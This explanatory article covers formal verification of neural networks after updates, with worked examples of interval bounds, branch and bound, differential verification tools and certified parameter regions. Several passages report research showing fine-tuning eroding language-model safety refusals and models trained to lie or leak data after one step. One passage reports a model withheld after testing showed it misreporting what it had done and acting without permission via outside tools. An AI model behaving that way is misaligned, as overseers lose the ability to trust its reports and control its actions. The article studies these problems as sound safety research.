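# Formal verification of neural networks after parameter updates, and the problem of specifying harm

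## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (pixel values, sensor readings, text encoded as numbers), passes it through layers of simple arithmetic and returns another list. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine which function it computes, and training sets them. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers have long used as a test case have about 13,000 parameters each, while even small language models have several billion.

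A network's parameters usually change after the first round of training. Developers fine-tune the network (train it further on a smaller, more specialised data set), compress it so that it runs faster, or adjust it to fix mistakes. Any such change to the parameters is an update. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that most updates shift weights across one or many layers, whereas a revision to an ordinary program often touches only a small part of it. A programmer can read the changed lines of a program, but nobody can tell how a network's behaviour has changed by reading a few million slightly different decimals.

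### How updates change behaviour

The best-documented problem concerns safety training in language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests before release, and customers then fine-tune them for their own purposes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that a small number of harmful training examples could undo the refusals, and that ordinary instruction-following examples with nothing harmful in them could also weaken them.

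Later work has given a better idea of when this happens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary benign data did comparatively little damage, but some harmless-looking data did a great deal. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 5% of 520 harmful requests after fine-tuning on one set of harmless examples, and 69% after fine-tuning on a closely matched set. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values deserve little weight, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports something similar for three models that take speech as input. After fine-tuning on selected benign recordings, the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from single digits to as high as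 87%. In both studies the researchers picked or built the data for its effect, so neither gives the risk from a typical customer's fine-tuning, but both show that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe.

The usual response is to test the updated model. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for fine-tuning data. Its procedure first fine-tunes the model and runs a safety evaluation, then releases the model if it passes. The paper makes the strong assumption that the evaluation is a gold standard, and it sets aside attacks that get around it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured the spread of harmfulness scores across five models fine-tuned in much the same way. It also found that fine-tuning could make the answers of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, more toxic even though the model still refused most of the requests,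 a change that a count of refusals would miss.

Companies also use testing to decide whether to release their largest new models. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas of internal testing. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Testing worked here because it found bad behaviour, and one real instance is enough to prove that a model can behave badly. A clean result would have been weaker evidence, since it would have covered only the situations the testers tried.

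### The parts of a claim

A proof about a neural network requires an exact statement. A verification claim has three parts: a network N with fixed parameters, an input domain D (the set of inputs the claim covers), and a specification S (the condition the outputs must meet). The claim is that the output N(x) satisfies S for every input x in D.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to show everything that follows:

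- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- y = h2 − h1

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Most networks that verifiers handle contain it. Let the domain be all pairs (x1, x2) with both inputs between 0 and 1, and let the specification be y ≥ −0.5.

A short calculation confirms this claim, but changing any one part of it can easily make it false. If an update raises the weight on h1 in the last line from 1 to 1.6, then at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 both hidden neurons equal 1, the output is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the specification fails. It also fails if the network stays the same but x2 can go down to −1, because the output at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 is −2. A proof of the original claim doesn't cover either case.

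For an image classifier, the standard claim is local robustness. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, define this to mean that, for a given input x and a distance δ, the network gives the same answer for every input less than δ away from x as it does for x. If x is a photograph of a stop sign, the claim is that no change to the pixels smaller than δ will change the network's answer. They add that this guarantee covers only a small region around a single point, so a robustness certificate for one photograph does not apply to another.

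A verifier is a program that tries to prove claims like these. It is sound if it never accepts a network that violates the specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true specification of the kind it handles. Neither property is enough to make a verifier useful, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Safety depends on soundness, and many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete because this makes them faster. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove a claim, the claim may still be true.

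### Tests, average cases and worst cases

People use the word "guarantee" for different things. Someone could test the two-neuron network by drawing a thousand random inputs and checking that y stays above −0.5 each time. By itself, passing this test shows that the specification holds at those thousand points out of infinitely many.

If the inputs to the same thousand runs are independent draws from a stated distribution, the runs also give an average-case guarantee, which is a bound on the expected failure rate over that distribution. If none of the runs fails, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That is enough for many purposes, but a network could meet this bound and still violate its specification on one millionth of its domain. A thousand random draws would miss that violation 99.9% of the time. The bound also no longer applies if the inputs come from elsewhere,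 for instance from a person looking for the failure.

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no input in the domain leads to failure, no matter how rare the input is or who chooses it. Verifiers are designed to provide this kind of guarantee, and "proof" has this meaning from here on.

There is some evidence that the difference between testing and proof matters in practice, even when testers search for failures cleverly instead of sampling at random. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. It included SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some of which contain violations planted to be hard for standard search methods to find. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found valid violations in 45 of the 60. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches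 by projected gradient descent (repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that makes the output worse), found none. The problems are artificial, but anyone who relied on that search alone would have missed the violations in all 45.

### Bounding the two-neuron network

The cheapest way to reason about infinitely many inputs at once is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit, and pushes the limits through layer by layer. For a difference, the lowest possible value is the lower limit of the first term minus the upper limit of the second. For ReLU, any negative limit becomes zero. With both inputs in [0, 1]:

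- x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so h1 lies in [0, 1]
- x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so h2 lies in [0, 2]
- y = h2 − h1 lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]

The method is sound, so y never leaves [−1, 2]. But this bound doesn't prove the specification, which requires a lower limit of at least −0.5. For y to equal −1, h2 would have to be 0 while h1 is 1. This is impossible, because h2 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h1 is also 0. The interval still includes −1 because the method doesn't account for the fact that both neurons have the same inputs.

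We can recover that fact by splitting the problem into two cases, one for each sign of the input to the ReLU in h1. This ReLU is the difficult part of the network because its input can have either sign.

If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2. Since h2 is always x1 + x2, y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which lies in [0, 2].

If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0, so y = x1 + x2, which again lies between 0 and 2.

The true range of y is therefore [0, 2], so the specification holds with a margin of 0.5, the distance between the lowest output and the limit. The split would not have helped plain interval arithmetic, which in the first case would still put h1 in [0, 1] and h2 in [0, 2] and give a lower bound of −1 again. It helps the algebraic calculation because the network is linear once the sign is fixed, and the x1 terms cancel.

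There is a compromise between the crude interval and the exact split. Where the input z of a ReLU ranges over [−1, 1], the straight line (z + 1)/2 never lies below ReLU(z). Putting that line in place of h1 gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

That proves the specification without a split, but with no margin. If the specification were y ≥ −0.4, the straight-line bound would be too loose to prove it, and a split would be necessary. Modern verifiers rely mostly on linear bounds like this one.

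### Branch and bound

Verifiers automate the same procedure, which is called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound on the output over the whole domain. If the bound meets the specification, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier takes the input with the worst approximate output and runs it through the real network. If the real output violates the specification, that input is a counterexample and the claim is false. Otherwise the violation existed only in the approximation, so the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each half. It stops when it has proved every piece or found a counterexample.

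A verifier can split the problem in two ways. ReLU splitting creates one branch where a neuron's input is positive and another where it is negative. Input splitting divides the input domain into smaller boxes. On the two-neuron network, cutting the range of x1 into k equal slices and using plain intervals on each gives a lower bound of −1/k. Two slices prove a bound of −0.5, but no finite number reaches the true minimum of 0, while one ReLU split is enough to reach it. Ugare and colleagues describe ReLU splitting as the method that scales to high-dimensional inputs. Input splitting has worked well on networks with few inputs.

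Ugare and colleagues also give an example with four ReLUs. The first bound falls 7 short of what the specification requires. After four splits, the verifier has computed nine bounds and proved each of the five remaining pieces. Settling the sign of all four ReLUs would have required 2⁴ = 16 pieces. Most of the skill in building a verifier lies in reducing the number of pieces, through tighter bounds, so that fewer pieces need splitting, and better guesses about which neuron to split next.

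### Why the cases multiply

With n neurons of undecided sign, there are up to 2ⁿ pieces. The collision-avoidance networks mentioned above have 300 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. In practice, many signs are already determined. For example, the input of h2 in the two-neuron network cannot be negative, so there is no need to split on it.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and a fast method for solving any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody knows such a method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so no verifier is likely to decide this question quickly for every network.

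A network can encode a logic puzzle, which helps explain the result. One such puzzle is 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The sum a + b + (1 − c) counts how many of the clause's three parts are true, so ReLU(1 − sum) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Let the first output be 1 minus the total of these terms over all clauses, so that it reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds. To rule out inputs like 0.5, let the second output be the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term in this sum is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

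The puzzle has no solution exactly when no input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is at most 0, so a complete verifier that was always fast would solve 3-SAT fast. VNN-COMP includes a hundred networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, half of them solvable. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided all hundred. Two other tools solved all 50 solvable puzzles, which requires finding only one suitable input for each, but proved none of the 50 unsolvable ones, which requires ruling out every branch.

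### What current verifiers can handle

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 specifications and refuting 1,182. That rate slightly overstates the field's abilities, because nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark of very small networks, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem in it. Without that benchmark the rate is 91%. However, the designers of several benchmarks removed the easy problems in advance, which lowers the rate.

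The table gives the winner's results on a few benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What the specification requires | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | Stability of a drone controller | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same label for all points in a box around a sentence and its rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct turn advice to aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
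| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | Same label after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for the largest network but left a fifth of the CIFAR-100 problems unresolved. The number of neurons whose sign is undecided over the domain seems to matter more, and it depends on the size of the domain and how the developers trained the network. Even so, the largest network in the competition has only 138 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the 8-billion-parameter model in the fine-tuning experiments. The benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind language models, consists of two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters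 each. The benchmark's designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

Branch and bound is worth the extra computation on some problems and unnecessary on others. SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true specifications for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, while the leading tools proved all 139 with a limit of about two minutes each. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 of 121. Some of the hardest problems involve networks that their developers trained specifically to be provable. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness claims about six such networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per claim. It ran out of time on 2,994 claims overall, and on 14% of those about the worst network.

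The specifications include robustness, limits on prediction error, monotonicity (a larger input must give a larger output), and physical constraints on a power grid. All of them are conditions on numbers. safeNLP comes closest to language. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark defines a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings, and the verifier checks that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the whole box the same label. The proof does not show that the box contains every sentence with the same meaning. The networks violated the condition in 662 of 1,080 cases, although their developers had trained them with it in mind.

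Even if a verification algorithm is proved sound, the software that implements it can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers because of a late bug, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, gave none. But these counts cover only some errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof goes undetected unless somebody finds a violation. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

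All these results hold for one fixed set of parameters. After an update, a conventional verifier starts from scratch, even if the weights have barely changed. Ugare and colleagues built a tool, IVAN, that saves the splits from the old network's proof and uses them to guide the proof for the new one. On average, this made the second proof 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu. The second proof is still a full proof about the new network. The competition's latest specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows one specification to refer to several networks, so a claim can now also relate an updated network directly to the original.

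## Bounding the difference between the old and the updated network

Someone who has already checked a network carefully may not want to check the updated version from scratch. They can instead check only whether the update changed anything that matters. They can do this without specifying correct behaviour, because the old network serves as the reference. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that specifying what a network should do is at best a partly solved problem, whereas equivalence to an existing network is fairly easy to express.

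### What "equivalent" can mean

Let f be the old network, f′ the updated one and D the input domain. Researchers have tried to prove three relations between them:

- ε-equivalence: for every input in D, each output of f′ is within ε of the matching output of f.
- Top-1 equivalence: for every input in D, f and f′ give the highest score to the same label.
- δ-Top-1 equivalence: f and f′ agree on the top label for every input in D where f's confidence in its answer is at least δ.

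Confidence here means the output of the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The threshold δ is at least one half.

None of these relations reliably separates harmful updates from harmless ones. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks score five possible actions on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, and the system advises the action with the lowest score. Suppose "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, 0.02 below "strong left". An update could reverse their order, and so change the advice, while the new network remained ε-equivalent to the old one for ε = 0.05. An update that adds 10 to every score violates ε-equivalence for any ε below 10, but the pilot would get the same advice.

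Top-1 equivalence handles both of those cases, but it also holds when both networks give the same wrong answer. It can fail on an image of nothing but static, where no label is right and a changed answer does no harm. Teuber and colleagues consider top-1 equivalence typically impossible to prove over large parts of the input space, because pruning a network (deleting some of its connections or neurons) always changes its behaviour somewhere.

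δ-Top-1 equivalence ignores inputs on which the old network was unsure. If the old network never reaches confidence δ anywhere in D, the relation holds and guarantees nothing. It also places no limit on what the new network does where the old one hesitated, so f′ may be confidently wrong there. And it fails when an update corrects a mistake that the old network made with confidence, which is presumably what the developer wanted.

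### Why subtracting two separate bounds fails

Take the two-neuron network from the previous section, and let an update raise the weight on h1 in the last line from 1 to 1.1:

- old: y = h2 − h1
- new: y′ = h2 − 1.1·h1

Interval bound propagation puts y in [−1, 2] and y′ in [−1.1, 2]. These ranges alone show only that y′ − y lies between −1.1 − 2 = −3.1 and 2 − (−1) = 3, which is too loose to be a useful bound on the effect of changing one weight by a tenth.

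Tighter bounds on each network wouldn't solve the problem. The true ranges are [0, 2] for y and [−0.1, 2] for y′, and subtracting one from the other still gives [−2.1, 2]. This range is too wide because the subtraction pairs the lowest value of y′ at one input with the highest value of y at another, although both networks always receive the same input. Subtracting the formulas before bounding anything gives y′ − y = −0.1·h1, whose exact range is [−0.1, 0] because h1 ranges over [0, 1].

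The old output never falls below 0 and the update lowers it by at most 0.1, so the new output never falls below −0.1. The updated network therefore satisfies the specification y ≥ −0.5 with a margin of 0.4, and this proof doesn't require verifying the new network on its own. It does require knowing the old network's margin. The straight-line bound in the previous section proved only that y ≥ −0.5, and subtracting 0.1 from that gives a bound of −0.6, which is too low to prove the specification.

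Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) showed in *ReluDiff* that ordinary verifiers handled this problem badly at the time. They joined two identical networks into one that outputs the difference between them, and tested whether two leading tools could prove that this output is always zero. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly could not have proved it however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

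### Carrying the difference through a layer

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in the old network with its counterpart in the new one, so the two networks can differ only in their weights. It works through both networks together and keeps three ranges for each pair: the old value, the new value and the difference between them.

Each layer begins with multiplication by weights. If the old neuron sends the value a through a weight w, and the new one sends a′ through w′, then

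w′a′ − wa = w′(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)a.

The term w′(a′ − a) comes from differences in earlier layers, and (w′ − w)a comes from the weight change in this layer. ReluDiff sums both terms over all incoming connections.

The next step is to bound the difference after the ReLU. Each neuron in the pair is always on (its input is never negative), always off, or undecided, which makes nine combinations. If both are off, the difference is zero, and if both are on, it passes through unchanged. If one is on and the other off, the difference is the value of the neuron that is on, negated if that neuron is in the old network. If one is off and the other undecided, the difference lies between zero and the undecided neuron's largest value, which is likewise negated if that neuron is in the old network.

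That leaves three combinations in which at least one neuron is undecided and neither is always off. For these, ReluDiff uses the fact that a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. If the new input exceeds the old one by Δ, the new output exceeds the old output by at least 0 and at most Δ.

To see this on the two-neuron network, let the update also change the first layer, so that h1′ = ReLU(1.1·x1 − x2). The old input to this ReLU lies in [−1, 1] and the new one in [−1, 1.1], so both neurons are undecided. Subtracting their output ranges would put h1′ − h1 in [−1, 1.1]. But the two inputs differ by only 0.1·x1, which lies in [0, 0.1], so h1′ − h1 lies in [0, 0.1] as well. In the last layer,

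y′ − y = −1.1·(h1′ − h1) − 0.1·h1,

which lies in [−0.21, 0]. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives exactly −0.21, so the bound has no slack at all.

The bound is more often too loose for larger networks. When it is, ReluDiff splits the domain in two along one input and computes the bound again on each half. It chooses the input by estimating how strongly each one affects the difference between the networks, whereas ReluVal estimates the effect on a network's output. On one group of ACAS Xu tasks, ReluVal had to check more than 66 million pieces of the domain and ReluDiff about 66,000.

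### Keeping the formulas

ReluDiff loses precision at an undecided neuron because it replaces the formula for the difference with a constant interval. Suppose the inputs to a pair of neurons differ by 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, where x1 and x2 both range over [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, ReluDiff records the difference as [−0.4, 0.4]. This interval omits how the difference depends on x1 and x2, so ReluDiff cannot cancel those terms in later layers.

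Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, bound the difference with sloping lines so that the formula survives. If the difference Δ before the ReLU runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the difference afterwards lies between

−l·(Δ − u)/(u − l) and u·(Δ − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is 0 when Δ = l and rises to u when Δ = u. In the example, the lines are 0.05·x1 − 0.05·x2 − 0.2 and 0.05·x1 − 0.05·x2 + 0.2. The gap between them is 0.4 everywhere, half of ReluDiff's 0.8. The lines also keep x1 and x2 as variables, which can still cancel against other terms.

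NeuroDiff also introduces new variables for the differences at some hidden neurons. If one uncertain difference feeds into two later neurons and the network then subtracts one from the other, ordinary interval arithmetic counts the uncertainty twice. Representing the difference with a single variable lets part of the uncertainty cancel. Each added variable makes the calculation larger, so NeuroDiff limits their number and starts with the earliest layers, where errors can grow the most.

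Paulsen and Wang illustrate these methods on a small network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. The update rounds its weights to whole numbers. Analyzing the two networks separately bounds the output difference within [−21.83, 21.12]. ReluDiff narrows that to [−3.11, 2.56], the sloping lines to [−1.97, 1.42] and the extra variable to [−1.65, 1.18].

### Why the top answer needs a confidence threshold

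Teuber and colleagues built a tool, VeryDiff, that tracks the difference between two networks using zonotopes, which express each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Tracking the difference made ε-equivalence much easier to prove. But they found that a tight bound on the difference doesn't help prove Top-1 equivalence, which means that the two networks choose the same label, and tracking the difference slowed those proofs down.

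A bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs is not enough to prove top-1 equivalence. Let m be the lead of the old network's top label over some other label, and suppose the update can reduce that lead by at most d. Top-1 equivalence requires the new lead to be at least 0 whenever m ≥ 0, but the bound guarantees only that it is at least −d. However small d is, the bound therefore cannot rule out a change of label on inputs where the old network is almost tied.

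A confidence threshold supplies the missing slack. If the old network's confidence in its answer is at least δ, then its lead over every other label is at least

t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

This is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and about 4.6 for δ = 0.99. The new network must then give the same answer whenever d is no more than t. An update that moves every score by at most ε can shrink a lead by at most 2ε. A proof of ε-equivalence with ε = 1 therefore guarantees the same answer wherever the old network was at least 88% confident.

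None of this removes the worst-case difficulty. Earlier work had shown that deciding ε-equivalence is as hard in general as verifying a single ReLU network, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. Top-1 equivalence with a confidence threshold is at least as hard.

### What the tools have proved

| Tool | Networks and update | Claim | Proved | Best or nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
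| ReluDiff | 49 networks for aircraft advice, handwritten digits and phone-sensor data; 32-bit weights cut to 16 bits | ε between 0.05 and 1 | 745 of 842 | ReluVal: 413 |
| NeuroDiff | 45 ACAS Xu networks on one hard property; same update | ε = 0.01 | 41 of 45 in 3.2 hours | Upgraded ReluDiff: 15 of 45 in 15.5 hours |
| NeuroDiff | Digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons, 21 pixels free to take any value; same update | ε = 1 | 100 of 100 in 17 minutes | Upgraded ReluDiff: 30 of 100 in 40 hours |
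| VeryDiff | ACAS Xu networks after pruning | ε-equivalence | 150 | α,β-CROWN: 121 (VeryDiff 15 times faster at the median) |
| VeryDiff | Digit classifiers after pruning | ε-equivalence | 352 | α,β-CROWN: 175 |
| VeryDiff | Particle-physics classifiers after pruning and retraining | δ-Top-1 equivalence | 77 | α,β-CROWN: 18 (VeryDiff 325 times faster at the median) |

The hours in the NeuroDiff rows include tasks that timed out at 30 minutes, so they understate how much more time the slower tool needed. The median speed-ups for VeryDiff cover only the problems that both tools solved.

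The particle-physics networks sort the debris of collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They have to run in real time, so their developers want them as small as possible. VeryDiff proved its claims about these networks over wide ranges of inputs, whereas most earlier work covered only small neighbourhoods of particular images. But some of the guarantees are weak. For three of these networks, neither tool could prove anything below a confidence threshold of 99.99999%.

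α,β-CROWN remained better at showing that two networks are *not* equivalent. On the pruned digit classifiers it found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62. A developer with both tools would reasonably use one to look for differences and the other to prove that none exist.

The older results have two limitations. ReluDiff's experiments bounded only the change in the target label's score, so another label's score could have overtaken it even if the bound held. The updates were also tiny, since cutting a weight of ordinary size from 32 bits to 16 changes it by about a tenth of a percent at most. Even with this update, NeuroDiff began to have trouble on the digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons and about 4 million parameters once every pixel could vary by more than 6 grey levels out of 255. Teuber and colleagues tested larger changes and warn that the advantage of tracking differences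 may shrink as the weights move further apart.

### Reusing the old proof

A developer who has a proof about the old network can also try the same proof on the new weights. If the proof still holds, the new network meets the original specification, however much its outputs have changed. Difference tracking instead shows that the two networks behave alike.

IVAN, the tool by Ugare and colleagues, keeps the old splits in a specification tree, with a fork for each ReLU split and a leaf for each piece that the verifier proved. The tree contains the names of neurons but none of their weights, so it applies to any network with the same architecture. Its leaves cover every case, so proving the specification on all of them proves it for the new network. If the proof fails on a leaf, the verifier splits that leaf further in the usual way, and the method remains sound and complete.

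In a four-ReLU example, starting from the leaves of the old tree requires computing five bounds instead of nine. IVAN then checks how much each split improved the bound on the old network. The split at the root contributed little, so IVAN deletes it and one of the two branches below it. The proof then needs only three bounds, one for each remaining leaf. IVAN also uses the recorded improvements to rank neurons for any new splits it needs.

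The largest speedup in the experiments was a factor of 43, on a digit classifier with weights rounded to 16-bit integers. Proof time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, and pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28. The average speedup for image classifiers was only 2.4. Easy problems hardly benefit because their trees are already small. Coarser rounding also reduces the speedup. For ACAS Xu, IVAN cut the total time by a factor of 9.5 after rounding to 16 bits and 3.1 after rounding to 8 bits.

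Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random in five image classifiers to find when reusing the old tree stops saving time. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a fresh proof. At 5% it was slower on one of the five networks, and at 10% it was slower on four. It was slower because the old tree's splits no longer suited the changed network and took more time than they saved.

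They also derived a condition that guarantees the old tree will work when an update changes only the last layer. The size of the weight change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) must be no more than the proof's margin divided by the largest possible length of the vector entering the last layer. If the specification combines several outputs, the divisor also includes the size of the coefficients that combine them. For the two-neuron network, the proof that splits on h1 has a margin of 0.5, and the vector (h1, h2) is never longer than 2. The old proof therefore remains valid for any change of size up to 0.25, which includes the step from 1 to 1.1. The weight on h1 alone could actually rise by 0.5 before the specification failed, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

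Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to Reluplex, which verifies a network by searching for a counterexample. Reluplex rules out a branch when it finds a linear equation that cannot be satisfied within the known limits on its variables. Their tool, DeepInc, rebuilds that equation with the new weights, tightens the limits and checks whether the contradiction still holds. If not, it resumes the ordinary search from that branch. When the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc first searches the branch that contained it, then nearby branches.

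In most tests with small modifications, DeepInc was faster than a fresh search, sometimes by several orders of magnitude when the property held both before and after the modification. Where it was slower, there were signs that the modification, although small, had essentially changed how the network behaved. In one worked example, after a large change of weights, the branch with the old counterexample no longer contains one, so DeepInc has to go through every other branch to prove that the property now holds.

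Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, consider networks that keep learning while in use, such as a model that adapts to a particular driver's habits. Their system would check each new version before anything relies on its output, and would stop for repairs if the check failed. Because these checks must be fast, the system keeps the old division of the input domain for as long as possible. It skips rechecking a piece of the domain if the weights have changed by less than an already proven tolerance, and otherwise reuses the results for unchanged layers. Wei and Liu report speed-ups of up to 100 times in experiments that covered both changing inputs and changing networks.

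All of these tools require the new weights, unlike methods that certify a whole region of weights before the update is known.

### Closeness and acceptability

A small difference from the old network is neither sufficient nor necessary for acceptable behaviour. Suppose the old two-neuron network had a weight of 1.5 on h1. Its lowest output would be −0.5, the lowest value the specification allows. Raising the weight to 1.51 changes the output by at most 0.01 but breaks the specification. In contrast, replacing the last line of the original network with y′ = 10·h2 changes the output by as much as 18. Because h2 is never negative, the new network still meets the specification, with the same margin as the original network.

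Proving that the updated network stays close to the old one is sufficient only if the old network is also proved to meet the specification by a margin larger than the update could remove. Otherwise, the two networks can be proved equivalent and still share a fault. For example, if an ACAS Xu network gives the wrong advice for some input, a compressed copy proved Top-1 equivalent to it would give the same wrong advice for that input.

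Some updates are meant to change behaviour. Yang and colleagues use DeepInc for repair, where the developer wants the new network to satisfy a property that the old one violates and keep the properties that the old one satisfies. Requiring the two networks to be equivalent over the full domain would rule out the repair. It would also rule out most useful fine-tuning of language models, since a company that trains a model on its own support manuals wants the model's answers to change.

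The equivalence requirement can be limited to inputs where the old behaviour is worth keeping. For a language model, these might be the requests it ought to refuse, with "no worse than the old model" used in place of a definition of harm. But the claim would cover only a specified set of inputs, so someone would have to state exactly which requests belong to it. This brings back much of the specification problem that equivalence seemed to avoid.

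## Certifying a region of parameters in advance

The tools in the previous section need the new weights before they can prove anything. A developer can instead prove, before any update, that every parameter setting in some region meets the specification. Any update that stays inside the region is then certified, whatever data or training algorithm produced it. If an update would take the parameters outside the region, the developer moves them back to a point inside.

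In the two-neuron network, let an update change only the weight on h1 in the last line:

y = h2 − (1 + a)·h1

When x1 ≥ x2, this equals (2 + a)·x2 − a·x1. For positive a, its lowest value is −a, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. For negative a, and whenever x1 < x2, the output never falls below 0. The specification y ≥ −0.5 therefore holds for every input exactly when a ≤ 0.5. If fine-tuning proposes a = 0.8, the developer sets a to 0.5 and doesn't need a new proof.

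Testing a network before an update can't replace certifying a region of parameters, because a model's current answers don't determine how it will behave after the update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty, but answered harmful questions, leaked data and lied after a single training step on harmless data. The researchers trained these models to fail, so the result doesn't measure the risk for an ordinary model.

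### What counts as a safe update

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give the idea a general form. Let θ stand for the current parameters, and let φ score the network's behaviour on one example, with lower scores better. In their experiments φ is one minus accuracy, so its average is the error rate. An update mechanism M takes the parameters and a new data set D′ and returns a change to the parameters. They define three terms:

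- M is a δ-safe update mechanism if, for every possible D′, the updated network's expected φ on the original task is at most δ.
- A locally invariant domain is a connected set of parameter settings that includes θ and in which every setting has an expected φ of at most δ.
- A maximal locally invariant domain is the largest such set, by a chosen measure of size such as volume.

"Every possible D′" includes data that someone chose maliciously. A mechanism that never changes the network is δ-safe, provided the original network meets the requirement, and the set containing only θ is a locally invariant domain. Neither helps someone who wants to train the network further, so the definition of the maximal domain matters.

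This guarantee covers every update that stays within the region, but it limits only the average failure rate over inputs. Suppose inputs to the two-neuron network are spread evenly over the domain. At a = 1, the specification fails wherever 3·x2 < x1 − 0.5, a thin triangle that covers 4.2% of the domain. A region certified for a failure rate of at most 5% could include every a up to about 1.07, whereas the region certified for all inputs stops at 0.5.

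Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already defined a stricter kind of region, the "maximal safe set of weights". It contains every weight setting for which the network maps all inputs in a given set to safe outputs. Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a fixed value, and the paper used boxes of safe weights to bound the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) extended this to controllers that run indefinitely. The controller draws its weights at random and rejects any draw outside the certified box.

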